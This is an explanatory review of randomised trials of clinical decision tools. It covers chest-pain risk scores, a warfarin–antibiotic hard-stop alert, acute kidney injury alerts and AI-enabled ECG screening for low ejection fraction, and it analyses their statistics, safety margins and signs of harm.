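The program estimated a probability below 2.5% for both diseases in 27% of those 840 patients, and nobody in this group had either disease within 90 days, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. By the rule of three, the true rate in this group of about 227 could still be as high as 1.3%. That is below the 2.5% cut-off, so the result supports the advice to stop testing.

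That 27% also limits how many needless scans the advice could prevent. Suppose that about a quarter of the trial's patients were below 2.5% for both diseases and that, without advice, a third of them would have had a needless high-dose scan, as in the control group as a whole. Cancelling all of those scans would have lowered the overall rate by about 9 points. The trial found a fall of 8. To achieve that from these patients alone, doctors would have had to follow the advice almost every time, which is unlikely. Either the suggestion to start with blood tests also prevented many scans in the next risk band, or chance enlarged the effect.

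The lower rate of adverse events is reassuring, but it covers many kinds of harm and does not measure how often doctors missed a diagnosis. The trial also had too few patients, about 270 in each group, to measure how often that happened.

Cardiovascular Business reported that patients in the intervention group were no more satisfied, which the investigators blamed on the lack of shared decision-making. Satisfaction had risen in Charlotte, where patients received the printout. In the four-centre trial, the plan was to send the printout only to the doctor and the medical record. A later trial put the same kind of estimate into an aid for doctors and patients to discuss.

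## Chest-pain scores and decision aids tested against usual care

The two Kline trials together randomised fewer than 1,000 patients. An earlier trial, more than ten times the size of both combined, had already printed a computed probability for doctors. Later trials linked a risk score to a rule for sending patients home or showed the risk to the patients themselves. All of these trials compared the tool with usual care, which varied between trials about as much as the tools did.

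### A probability on every electrocardiogram

ACI-TIPI, the regression equation that Kline compared with his own program, estimates the probability of acute coronary syndrome. *Predictive instrument aids triage in ED* (2002) reports that an earlier version needed a calculator, which nobody wanted to carry. Hospitals then put the figures on wall charts, but staff covered them with other notices. Harry Selker and colleagues solved this by having the ECG machine calculate the probability and print it at the top of the tracing.

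*Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998) reports a controlled trial with 10,689 patients in ten American emergency departments. Some ECGs carried a printed probability of acute cardiac ischemia and others did not. The abstract does not call the trial randomised or explain how the investigators decided which ECGs would carry the probability. If they switched the printing on and off by the month, for example, a change in staffing or free beds could be mistaken for an effect of the printed probability.

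| Patients | Outcome | No figure | Figure printed | P for all placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ischaemia, hospitals with many coronary care beds and few monitored beds elsewhere | Sent home | 49% | 52% | 0.09 |
| No ischaemia, seen by an unsupervised trainee | Sent home | 45% | 56% | 0.008 |
| Stable angina, hospitals with many coronary care beds | Admitted to coronary care | 26% | 13% | 0.02 |
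| Stable angina, hospitals with many other monitored beds | Sent home | 10% | 21% | 0.02 |

Every row reports a subgroup, and the abstract gives no result for all patients without ischaemia. The effect on trainees is believable, since an inexperienced doctor working alone has the most to learn from a computed risk. But the investigators could divide patients by diagnosis, type of hospital and supervision, and with that many subgroups some would differ by chance. The abstract also projects more than 200,000 fewer unnecessary hospital stays a year among 6 million American patients. That is over 3% of those patients, so hospitals nationwide would have to do at least as well as those in the first row, where the result was not significant.

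The figure did not seem to make doctors careless. They admitted 96% of patients with a heart attack or unstable angina to a suitable unit with or without it. According to the trial plan on Grantome, the researchers also hoped to reduce mistaken discharges, but there is no sign that this happened.

*Evaluation of Technologies for Identifying Acute Cardiac Ischemia in Emergency Departments* (Lau, Ioannidis and Balk, 2001), a review for the American government, concluded that ACI-TIPI reduces unnecessary admissions, a firmer conclusion than these numbers support. The review also describes a trial of the Goldman protocol, another computer-derived prediction, which one teaching hospital introduced in a deliberately unobtrusive way. The protocol did not change admissions, length of stay or costs.

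### The HEART score in nine Dutch hospitals

Dutch doctors devised the HEART score from clinical experience, without fitting an equation to data. A doctor can add it up at the bedside, and it comes with advice on what to do next.

| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious | Moderately suspicious | Highly suspicious |
| ECG | Normal | Non-specific changes | Marked ST changes |
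| Age | 45 or under | 45 to 65 | 65 or over |
| Risk factors | None | One or two | Three or more, or known artery disease |
| Troponin | Normal | One to three times the limit | At least three times the limit |

A 50-year-old smoker with moderately suspicious pain, a normal ECG and a normal troponin scores 3, which is low risk, and the advice is to send him home without more tests. At 65 he would score 4, and the advice would be to keep him in hospital for observation and tests. For a score of 7 or more, the advice is prompt invasive treatment.

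Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain*, report a stepped-wedge trial in nine hospitals. Every six weeks, one more hospital switched to calculating the score. The analysis covered 3,648 patients who came in with chest pain in 2013 and 2014.

Admissions fell from 34% to 31%, and the share of patients who went home within four hours rose from 30.9% to 34.8%. After adjustment for time and hospital, the rise in patients going home within four hours was only 0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 7.0). The share of patients with at least one outpatient visit rose from 60% to 70%, but the adjusted difference was −0.9 percentage points, so the increase does not appear to be a result of sending people home early.

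Costs were €197 lower per patient with the score (interval from €876 lower to €450 higher). Poldervaart and colleagues nevertheless project savings of €40 million a year for the Netherlands and estimate a 99% chance that the score is cost-effective. That estimate depends on a gain of about 0.01 quality-adjusted life years, and nearly half the patients in that analysis had incomplete quality-of-life data.

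### What a 3-point margin allows

A tool for reducing tests only has to avoid causing harm, not prevent heart attacks. No trial can prove that two event rates are exactly equal, so investigators running a non-inferiority trial decide in advance the largest increase in harm they would accept, called the margin. The tool passes if the confidence interval rules out an increase that large.

Poldervaart's team set a non-inferiority margin of 3 percentage points for major adverse cardiac events within six weeks. These included heart attacks, unstable angina, procedures to open or bypass arteries, serious narrowings and deaths. They occurred in 18.9% of patients with the score and 22.2% with usual care. The adjusted difference was −1.3 points, and the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval was 2.1 points. This was below the margin, so the score was non-inferior to usual care.

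The score passed partly by luck. The upper limit lies 3.4 points above the estimate, so the score would have failed if the estimate had been exactly zero. The trial was imprecise because it recruited little more than half of the 6,600 patients planned. One large hospital withdrew a week before the start, and getting consent took longer than expected.

The margin was also generous. About 20% of patients with chest pain have acute coronary syndrome, and Poldervaart and colleagues cite estimates that doctors miss 2% to 6% of those cases. That is 0.4 to 1.2 missed cases per 100 patients with chest pain. The margin allowed up to 3 more per 100, which would more than triple even the higher figure.

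A bigger weakness is that the outcome does not distinguish heart attacks that doctors recognised on arrival from those they missed. It also includes narrowed arteries revealed by tests, so a tool that led to fewer tests could lower the event rate because doctors would find less disease.

The low-risk patients provide a better check, because the score would send them home. Fourteen of the 715 had an event (2.0%, interval 1.2% to 3.3%). But doctors departed from the advice for 291 of the 715 (41%), mostly by keeping them longer or repeating the troponin test. They gave no reason for more than half of the 291 and cited intuition for another quarter. The paper's discussion gives the departure rate as 18%, but that figure covers all scored patients and counts the advice as followed for everyone at intermediate risk.

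Events occurred in 3.8% of the low-risk patients whose doctors overruled the score and 0.7% of those whose doctors followed it. Doctors may have sensed which patients were at higher risk, but extra testing also finds more disease. Of the 11 patients with events whose doctors overruled the score, two had a normal first troponin and a raised second one, so their doctors might have missed these events if they had followed the advice.

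None of the 424 patients whose doctors followed the advice died, had a heart attack or needed an emergency procedure. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. The trial therefore supports the safety of the score as these doctors used it, which included overruling it for two in five low-risk patients. It is weaker evidence that following the score every time would be safe. When doctors ignore a tool, care in the two groups becomes more alike, which makes a non-inferiority trial more likely to find the tool non-inferior.

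### A second blood test and a rule for going home

The HEART Pathway adds a second troponin test three hours after the patient arrives. Patients with a score of 0 to 3 and two normal tests go home without further testing, and everyone else stays for a stress test or a scan of the arteries. Simon Mahler and colleagues individually randomised 282 patients to this rule or usual care at one North Carolina hospital between 2012 and 2014.

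| Outcome | HEART Pathway (141 patients) | Usual care (141 patients) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test or angiography within 30 days | 56.7% | 68.8% | 0.048 |
| Sent home without such a test | 39.7% | 18.4% | < 0.001 |
| Median stay | 9.9 hours | 21.9 hours | 0.013 |

Early discharge more than doubled, and that result is robust. The fall in testing, the main outcome, is fragile, because one more tested patient in the pathway group would have pushed the P-value above 0.05. Some tests were also postponed rather than avoided. Of the 66 low-risk patients, 21 had a test within 30 days, eight of them as outpatients. Mahler's team suspected that family doctors were uncomfortable leaving these patients untested. Two of the low-risk patients had positive stress tests. One then had an angiogram that found no disease, and the other's cardiologist presumed the result was a false positive.

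No patient sent home early had a heart attack, died or needed an artery opened or bypassed within 30 days. But only 56 patients in the pathway group went home early, so the true rate of these events could be as high as 5%. Nine of the 56 were not low-risk by the rule. The trial also had a safeguard that an ordinary hospital would lack. A second doctor scored each pathway patient independently, and the treating doctor was told if the second doctor rated a supposedly low-risk patient as high-risk.

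### Letting patients see the number

Chest Pain Choice is a printed sheet that shows patients their risk. Hess, Hollander and colleagues (2016), in *Shared decision making in patients with low risk chest pain*, tested it in six American emergency departments on 898 patients whom clinicians were considering for an observation unit. A coordinator calculated each patient's 45-day risk by Kline's attribute matching, updated with the first troponin result, and picked the matching sheet. Risks were rounded up for safety, so 2.3% became "3 of every 100 people like you". The clinician went through the sheet with the patient, who could choose to have a stress test now, see a heart specialist within three days, see their own doctor, or let the emergency doctor decide.

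The main outcome was patients' knowledge. Those who saw the sheet answered 4.2 of eight questions correctly, compared with 3.6 under usual care. The conversation took 1.3 minutes longer. The average score for how much clinicians involved patients in the decision more than doubled, from 7.9 to 18.3 out of 100, but remained low.

Patients also chose less care. With the sheet, 37% opted for the observation unit, compared with 52% without it, and the share having a stress test within 30 days fell from 45.6% to 38.1%. As in North Carolina, some testing moved elsewhere. Stress tests outside the outpatient setting fell by about 11 percentage points, but later outpatient tests rose by almost 4, offsetting about a third of the reduction.

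Hess and colleagues excluded events that doctors diagnosed during the first visit, so their safety measure is a better guide to missed cases than the Dutch one. One patient in the decision-aid group, who had chosen admission and tested negative on a stress test, had a heart attack after leaving hospital. The trial's safety board judged the heart attack unrelated to the decision aid. One event among 451 patients is compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

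The trial's own safety test was much weaker. It had a 78% chance of ruling out an increase of 5 percentage points, but the patients' computed risk averaged less than 4%. Even if the sheet had led doctors to miss every case, the increase would probably have been smaller than 5 points. Hess and colleagues accept that only a much larger trial could establish whether the sheet is safe.

### Advice, patients or room to improve?

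| Trial | What the doctor or patient received | Usual care | Effect on resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI-TIPI | Number for the doctor | About half of patients without ischaemia sent home | Small, and only in subgroups |
| HEART score | Score and advice for the doctor | Two-thirds went home from the emergency department | None detectable |
| HEART Pathway | Score, second troponin and discharge rule for the doctor | Half stayed about 22 hours or more | Twice as many early discharges |
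| Chest Pain Choice | Number and options for doctor and patient together | Half chose the observation unit | 15 points fewer chose it |

In Kline's Charlotte trial, a printed probability with no care pathway attached roughly halved needless high-dose imaging, although the number of stress tests did not fall. This suggests that a risk estimate can change care without a pathway, but patients also saw the printout, which may have contributed to the effect.

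Differences in usual care explain at least as much of the variation in the trials' results. Under usual care in the Netherlands, most patients went home from the emergency department, and three-quarters of emergency stays lasted less than six hours. In North Carolina, the investigators encouraged doctors in the control group to follow guidelines that called for a stress test or scan before discharge. A rule that lets doctors skip that test will save a great deal in such a hospital. Chest Pain Choice enrolled only patients whom clinicians were already thinking of keeping, so the sheet might prevent a stay for any of them.

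Poldervaart and colleagues suggest that the Dutch score saved little because doctors did not follow it, but this can explain only a small part of the result for admissions. If doctors had sent home all 67 low-risk patients they admitted, seven of whom turned out to have cardiac ischaemia, admissions would have fallen only from 31% to 27%. There was more to gain from discharging sooner the 232 low-risk patients who went home after a long wait.

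The North Carolina doctors departed from the advice for 29% of low-risk patients, against 41% in the Netherlands. This doesn't clearly show that they followed the advice more closely, because the Dutch investigators counted a second troponin test as a departure, while the HEART Pathway required one. By the Dutch definition, the North Carolina doctors would have departed from the advice for nearly every low-risk patient. The pathway may have worked partly because it included the extra test that doctors wanted before discharging a patient.

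The Chest Pain Choice trial cannot show how much patients' involvement contributed to its results, because the decision aid also informed their doctors. To separate these effects, a trial would have to assign different patients in the same hospitals to the risk estimate alone, the estimate with a rule for acting on it, or the estimate with a shared decision.

### What better troponin tests changed

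High-sensitivity troponin tests measure much smaller amounts of the protein than older tests, so doctors can rule out most heart attacks sooner. Six of the nine Dutch hospitals already used them during the trial, which may be another reason the score added so little. The North Carolina hospital used an older test because American regulators had not yet approved the newer kind.

Even with the older test, troponin alone would have missed only one cardiac event among the 141 patients in the pathway group, 130 of whom had normal results at both times. The full pathway rated only 66 patients as low-risk, and none of them had an event. Adding the score therefore meant recommending further tests for 64 more people to catch one more case. A more sensitive blood test might have caught that case without the score, but one patient is too few to judge.

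Faster blood tests also leave less room for a score to increase early discharge. A later American trial in several hospitals compared standard care with a protocol of high-sensitivity tests one hour apart. Doctors safely discharged 59.5% of patients under standard care and 57.8% with the protocol, and the adjusted difference was not significant. In the North Carolina trial, only 18% of the usual-care group had gone home early. The patients and definitions differ, but a tool that doubled early discharge in 2014 could not do so where almost 60% of patients already leave safely. AI tools for suspected heart attacks, covered in a later section, would also have to improve on this faster usual care.

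Safety has also become harder to prove. In the one-hour trial, 0.4% of patients in each group died or had a heart attack within 30 days. At that rate, a 3-percentage-point margin would be meaningless, because it would allow an eightfold increase. To have an 80% chance of ruling out even a doubling, from 0.4% to 0.8%, a trial that randomised patients individually would need about 3,100 patients in each group. That is over 20 times as many as the HEART Pathway trial had.

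## Trials in which alerts were followed by harm

The chest-pain trials were too small to detect rare harm, but investigators in two other lines of research saw signs of harm. In Philadelphia, an alert about a drug interaction delayed treatment that patients needed. The investigators attributed each delay to the alert but found no resulting injury. At two hospitals in New England, more patients died when their doctors saw an alert about kidney injury, but the investigators could not find a way for the alert to have caused the deaths.

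### Blocking a dangerous pair of drugs

Patients who take the anticoagulant warfarin are much more likely to bleed if they also take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania phoned doctors who ordered both, but some doctors kept ordering them together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a stronger measure than these calls.

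A window blocked the order when a clinician ordered both drugs at once, or ordered one for a patient already taking the other. In the window for the antibiotic, the combination was described as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Clinicians could bypass the alert by phoning the pharmacy or by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection in people with weak immune systems. They gave that reason only seven times. The investigators called the alert a "nearly hard stop" because, according to Penn Medicine, bypassing it was deliberately inconvenient.

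The trial began in August 2006 at two hospitals. It randomised 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, to the alert or to the usual phone call. The main outcome was whether the clinician reordered the drug within ten minutes. In the alert group, clinicians did not reorder after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%). In the control group, the software logged 148 orders that would have triggered an alert, and clinicians did not reorder after 20 of them (13.5%).

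The alert roughly halved the share of orders that clinicians repeated, from 86.5% to 42.8%. That is a bigger change in behaviour than almost any other alert has produced in a randomised trial of this kind, though it was largest in the first three months and then steadily declined. Strom and Schinnar write that the alert made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds of reordering.

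### Four delays in six months

The investigators checked every month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed, and found four in all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient who should have had it to prevent infection did not get it. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays or lack of treatment could have caused.

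Strom suggested in International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* that clinicians had probably got distracted halfway through and never phoned the pharmacy. The alert's wording may also have contributed, because it told clinicians ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic and didn't allow for patients who needed both. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes with good reason, as with some people who have HIV.

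About 8% of the 52 patients for whom the alert fired had a delay in getting their drugs (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 19%). There is no comparable figure for the control group, because the investigators looked only for delays that the alert had probably or definitely caused. Some control patients may also have got their drugs late for ordinary reasons.

### Why the ethics board stopped the trial

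The university's ethics board had first objected to the trial because its members were so sure the alert would work that they thought it might be unethical to withhold it from the control group. Strom pointed out in HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* that this amounted to calling the hospital's usual care unethical. The board eventually approved the trial on condition that the investigators monitored it monthly. In February 2007, the board judged the four delays serious enough to end the trial.

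David Bates defended this view of the risks in an editorial. He wrote that the antibiotic is the best drug for certain serious infections, and that for patients who have them, going without it was more dangerous than risking a bleed.

The investigators could follow each case from the blocked order to the missing drug, so the board did not need a statistical test. Stopping also lost little information, since the trial had less than a month left to run. But even if it had finished, the trial could not have shown whether the alert did more good than harm. The alert prevented about 85 repeat orders, and nobody counted how many bleeds that avoided. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that counting them would have required a further review of the records of patients who received both drugs.

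The hospitals went back to phone calls. Strom still saw a use for hard stops in rare cases where no exception is acceptable, such as when a doctor orders isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman.

### Alerts for acute kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is an abrupt fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It affects about 15% of hospital patients and causes no symptoms, so doctors detect it from a rise in blood levels of creatinine, a waste product. Doctors often miss the condition, and an alert could help them notice it, but there is no proven treatment for it in general. They can look for a cause, adjust fluids and stop drugs that may damage the kidneys.

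F. Perry Wilson and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of an alert for acute kidney injury at the University of Pennsylvania. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* reports 1,201 patients with the alert and 1,192 without. Software paged the patient's doctor and pharmacist within an hour and linked to guidelines, according to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*. Neither care nor outcomes changed detectably. The odds ratio was 1.25 for dialysis (0.90 to 1.74) and 1.16 for death (0.81 to 1.68), so the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit or a substantial harm.

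Medical Xpress published Yale University's press release about the trial under the title *Electronic alerts may do more harm than good for kidney patients* (2015). The headline is based on a subset of patients who had more specialist consultations and dialysis without getting better care. Wilson concluded only that the alerts were ineffective.

### More deaths at two of six hospitals

The next trial, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), was larger, with 6,030 patients randomised at four teaching and two non-teaching hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's chart. It showed that the patient had acute kidney injury and linked to a list of low-risk tests, but did not recommend a treatment. For half of these patients, the alert reached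 seven or more clinicians.

Clinicians responded slightly to the alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of alerted patients and 34.8% of control patients, and recorded the diagnosis for 70% and 63%. The main outcome, worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days, occurred in 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the control group, and 8.9% of each group died. But results differed greatly between teaching and non-teaching hospitals. In the table, the percentages for teaching hospitals were calculated by subtracting the figures for non-teaching hospitals from the published totals.

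| | Four teaching hospitals | Two non-teaching hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,265 | 765 |
| Main outcome, alert against control | 20.9% against 21.6% | 24.3% against 16.3% |
| Relative risk (95% interval) | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) | 1.49 (1.12 to 1.98) |
| Deaths, alert against control | 7.9% against 9.0% | 15.6% against 8.6% |
| Relative risk of death (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

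At the non-teaching hospitals, 59 alerted patients died, about 27 more than would have died at the control group's rate. At the teaching hospitals, about 27 fewer died than would have at the control group's rate, so the overall death rates were equal. Anyone who attributes the extra deaths to the alert also has to explain the lower number at the teaching hospitals, although chance could easily have produced that difference, which was smaller in relative terms.

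### Was it chance?

Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, and added a test for differences between them in May 2018, before the alert was running at either of the two hospitals where they later saw harm. But they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results.

Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and some of those divisions will show a large difference by luck. The p-value for the difference in deaths between teaching and non-teaching hospitals was 0.001. Multiplying it by 31, a strict correction, gives about 0.03. Death was also one of four outcomes compared (the combined outcome and its three parts), and correcting for that as well gives about 0.12. These corrections are too severe, because the 31 divisions overlap and teaching status is a natural way to sort hospitals. The planned test, which compared all six hospitals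 without grouping them, gave a borderline p-value of 0.05 for deaths.

The investigators also found much the same effect in all 18 subgroups they examined, which were defined by features such as age, sex and creatinine level. A later analysis of the 2015 trial had suggested that women, older patients and those with lower creatinine might benefit most from alerts. The 2021 results gave little support to that idea, which is a reason to be cautious about the hospital finding too.

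Two checks make chance a less likely explanation. Similar patients at the non-teaching hospitals two years earlier also had a death rate of 8.6%, so the control group's rate was not unusually low. The alerted patients were not much sicker at the start, and adjusting for their condition still left a relative risk of death of 1.58 (interval 1.08 to 2.31), down from 1.82.

Wilson and colleagues also cite their 2015 trial, in which 7.7% of alerted patients and 7.1% of control patients died. This adds very little evidence of harm, because the difference could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.58) and the trial took place at a university hospital, the type of hospital where there were fewer deaths with the alert in the 2021 trial.

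### Could a pop-up have caused the deaths?

The excess harm at the non-teaching hospitals was mainly in deaths, rather than in the kidney damage and dialysis one would expect if the alert had led clinicians to treat kidney injury badly. The investigators suspected that extra fluids had overloaded some patients' hearts and lungs, and ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They found no sign that fluids, drugs or specialist consultations accounted for the deaths. The type of clinician who saw the alert and the number of other alerts did not explain them either.

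This method could have missed a modest contribution because there were only 92 deaths to analyse. But the changes in care also look too small to explain the excess deaths. The alert increased orders for fluid drips by 3.8 percentage points overall (the published estimate, adjusted for differences between hospitals). If the increase was the same at the non-teaching hospitals, about 14 extra patients there received fluids. Even if the fluids had killed all 14, that would explain only half of the excess.

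Wilson and colleagues offer three other possible explanations. The alert may have distracted clinicians from more important problems, or made them feel they had to act for fear of being sued. Larger hospitals may also have safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that smaller ones lack. The trial tested none of these directly.

The 7-point difference amounts to one extra death for every 14 alerted patients. It is hard to believe that an alert that barely changed what clinicians did could have caused so many deaths. Most of the difference is probably due to chance, and some to the alerted patients' slightly worse condition at the start, but a smaller real harm is possible. Wilson and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating" and consider it premature to blame non-teaching status. They also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which is a stronger claim than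 their evidence supports. Their advice that hospitals should not introduce purely informational kidney alerts does not depend on the deaths, because the alert had no overall benefit.

The trial's safety monitoring was unlikely to catch a problem of this kind. Each interim analysis raises the risk of a false alarm, so trials set stricter thresholds for stopping early than for the final analysis. Here the guideline was to stop for harm at a p-value of 0.005 or below, and for benefit at 0.001 or below. The monitors compared all alerted patients with all control patients, which would hide an excess of deaths in 13% of patients. The final p-value for deaths at the non-teaching hospitals, 0.003, would have met the threshold for harm. But applying that threshold to every hospital separately would have raised the risk of stopping a harmless trial.

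### Kidney alerts with specific advice

Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, tested alerts that listed drugs to reconsider, because an alert that names only a problem leaves the doctor to work out what to do. The 5,060 patients had kidney injury and were taking anti-inflammatory painkillers, ACE inhibitors or related drugs, or proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid.

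The investigators had planned to include the two non-teaching hospitals and run a separate interim analysis there. The first interim analysis, at the teaching hospitals, showed no harm, but the ethics board refused to let the investigators extend the trial. The refusal spared patients a possible risk, but it also prevented the trial from checking whether the earlier deaths were due to chance. The board's requirements also limited how firmly the alert could advise stopping a drug.

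Clinicians stopped at least one of the listed drugs within 24 hours for 61.1% of patients in the alert group and 55.9% of the others. The main outcome occurred in 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance (P = 0.09). The relative risk of death within 14 days was 0.90, almost the same as at the teaching hospitals in 2021, but the rates of death in hospital at any time were nearly equal (14.1% and 14.4%).

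Patients on proton pump inhibitors seemed to do better with the alert. The main outcome occurred in 27% of them, against 31% of similar control patients. Stopping the drug cannot explain much of this difference. Clinicians stopped it for only about 5 percentage points more patients in the alert group, roughly 80 people, yet that group had about 66 fewer bad outcomes. The investigators estimated that stopping the drug accounted for about 11% of the effect. Guidelines are clearest about stopping painkillers, but clinicians were already stopping them for 79% of control patients, so the alert could add little.

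*Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024) tested replacing the standard message with recommendations that a doctor and a pharmacist wrote for each patient within an hour of an alert. The software then randomised the patient and delivered the note only in the intervention group. This design is unusually good because it shows how much of the advice doctors would have followed without seeing it. They followed 33.8% of the recommendations when they received the note and 24.3% when they did not. The note therefore led to about 700 additional actions among some 2,000 patients, or one for every three patients.

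| Trial | What clinicians received | Main outcome, intervention against control |
|---|---|---|
| Six hospitals, 2021 | Notice of kidney injury | 21.3% against 20.9% |
| Four hospitals, 2023 | Notice and list of drugs to reconsider | 23.1% against 25.3% |
| Seven hospitals, 2024 | Advice from a doctor and pharmacist | 19.8% against 18.4% |

In the 2024 trial, the interval for the difference runs from 1.1 points fewer bad outcomes to 3.8 points more. Other trials have also changed care without improving patients' kidneys. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined an alert with a standard set of measures for 2,208 patients in Nanjing. Clinicians diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but patients did no better. *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients* reports a similar result in 200 heart patients.

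The newest trial, *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (2026), intervened before the injury appeared. A machine-learning score identified patients at high risk, and a kidney specialist visited half of them. Pharmacy Times' *Early Nephrology Consultation Triggered by AI Fails to Prevent Acute Kidney Injury* (2026) reports that 42% of the visited patients and 36% of the control patients developed kidney injury, a difference that chance could easily produce among 180 people. Doctors fully followed 41% of the specialists' advice on drugs and fluids in the intervention group, compared with 68% in the control group, where a specialist came only if the doctors asked. Doctors seem more willing to act on advice they have requested, although they probably requested it for patients with more obvious problems.

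Treatment may still help some patients. Pharmacy Times cites BigpAK-2, an international trial in which a blood or urine marker guided care after major surgery, and moderate or severe kidney injury became less common.

### How an alert can harm

The best-documented danger of alerts is that they block needed care. The Philadelphia investigators observed this directly, although the harm they found was delay rather than injury. The trial's main outcome could not have revealed the problem, because an alert counted as a success if the clinician did not reorder the antibiotic within ten minutes, even when the patient needed it. The delays that led the board to stop the trial were probably among the 111 "desired" responses, much as the mistaken orders in the Boston blood-pressure trial would have counted as compliance.

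An alert can also prompt treatment that does not help. In the kidney trials, clinicians responded to alerts by giving more fluids and stopping more drugs, but the trials do not show that this hurt anyone. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies and found more dialysis with alerts and no fewer deaths, though kidney injury progressed less often. The extra dialysis could be unnecessary, or timely treatment for patients whom doctors would otherwise have missed. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, mentions a clearer sign of harm in heart surgery, where surgical infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics. A study that measured only the length of the courses would have missed this increase.

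The investigators in the 2023 kidney trial looked for such effects by choosing in advance what might go wrong if doctors stopped each drug. Stopping a proton pump inhibitor can cause bleeding in the gut, so they counted blood transfusions (26.2% with the alert, 27.3% without). Stopping a painkiller might lead to more opioid use, so they also counted opioid prescriptions (68.0% with the alert, 69.2% without).

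The idea that alerts cause harm by taking up doctors' attention remains conjecture. This kind of harm is also the hardest to detect, because it may fall on patients who have no alert. If reading kidney alerts leaves a doctor less time for everyone on the ward, a trial that randomises patients will show no difference, because alerted and control patients are harmed alike. Measuring this harm would require randomising whole wards or hospitals and counting outcomes among all their patients, including those the alert was not meant for.

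## Randomised trials of alerts driven by AI

Most alerts described so far followed rules that people wrote, such as four points for clot risk or two high readings for blood pressure. In machine learning, software instead adjusts a model until its predictions fit the outcomes in past patients' records, then applies the model to new patients. The equation in CLOT, the clot trial in children, was a simple example. Newer models can use the full trace of an ECG, the timing of nurses' notes or the text a doctor types.

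### What a learned model changes

The Boston clot score used eight facts, and a doctor could check each of them. A learned model may use thousands of numbers and usually returns a probability, so the hospital has to set the threshold for an alert. The reasons for a warning are also harder to see, because a neural network (a model with many layers of adjustable weights) doesn't list the facts behind it. A doctor who disagrees therefore can't point to the wrong item, as they could with the Boston score.

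Adding more inputs may improve predictions only slightly. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) describes a comparison of a standard early warning score with a machine-learning model on 2.08 million hospital stays in Denmark. The standard score adds up points for vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. The model, which also used laboratory results and medical history, correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients. Among patients whose standard score was already high, the gain was 78 per 10,000.

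Learned models are also prone to drift, a loss of accuracy after training as patients, tests or record-keeping change. In the first section's example, software fired for 18 patients with a condition and 98 without it. Suppose a new laboratory machine makes healthy people look slightly more ill, so that the software fires for 15% of them instead of 10%. False alerts will then rise from 98 to 147, and the share of alerts that are correct will fall from 16% to 11%. Fixed rules can drift too, but the item that has changed is easier to find.

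Retraining the model on newer records can correct drift, but any alert that prevented an event will look like a false alarm in those records (see the section on CLOT).

### Finding disease that doctors had missed

The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A low value means the heart pumps weakly. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, describe the condition as common and treatable, but often undiagnosed because early symptoms are vague. An echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) can confirm it.

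In 2021 Yao and colleagues published EAGLE, a trial of a neural network that estimates from an ordinary ECG whether the ejection fraction is low. The trial randomised primary care teams and ran from August 2019 to March 2020. The network analysed every patient's ECG, but only doctors in the intervention teams saw the results, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. A positive result triggered an e-mail suggesting an echocardiogram. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that more e-mails followed if the doctor neither ordered the scan nor explained why not.

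*Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* reports that doctors in the intervention teams made more new diagnoses of low ejection fraction within 90 days. They ordered about as many echocardiograms as the control teams, but more of them for patients with a positive result. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested the approach in hospital inpatients. The alerts mainly led doctors to consult a cardiologist, which again improved the yield of the scans without adding many. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a review that compares the two trials, notes that neither was designed to show that patients benefited.

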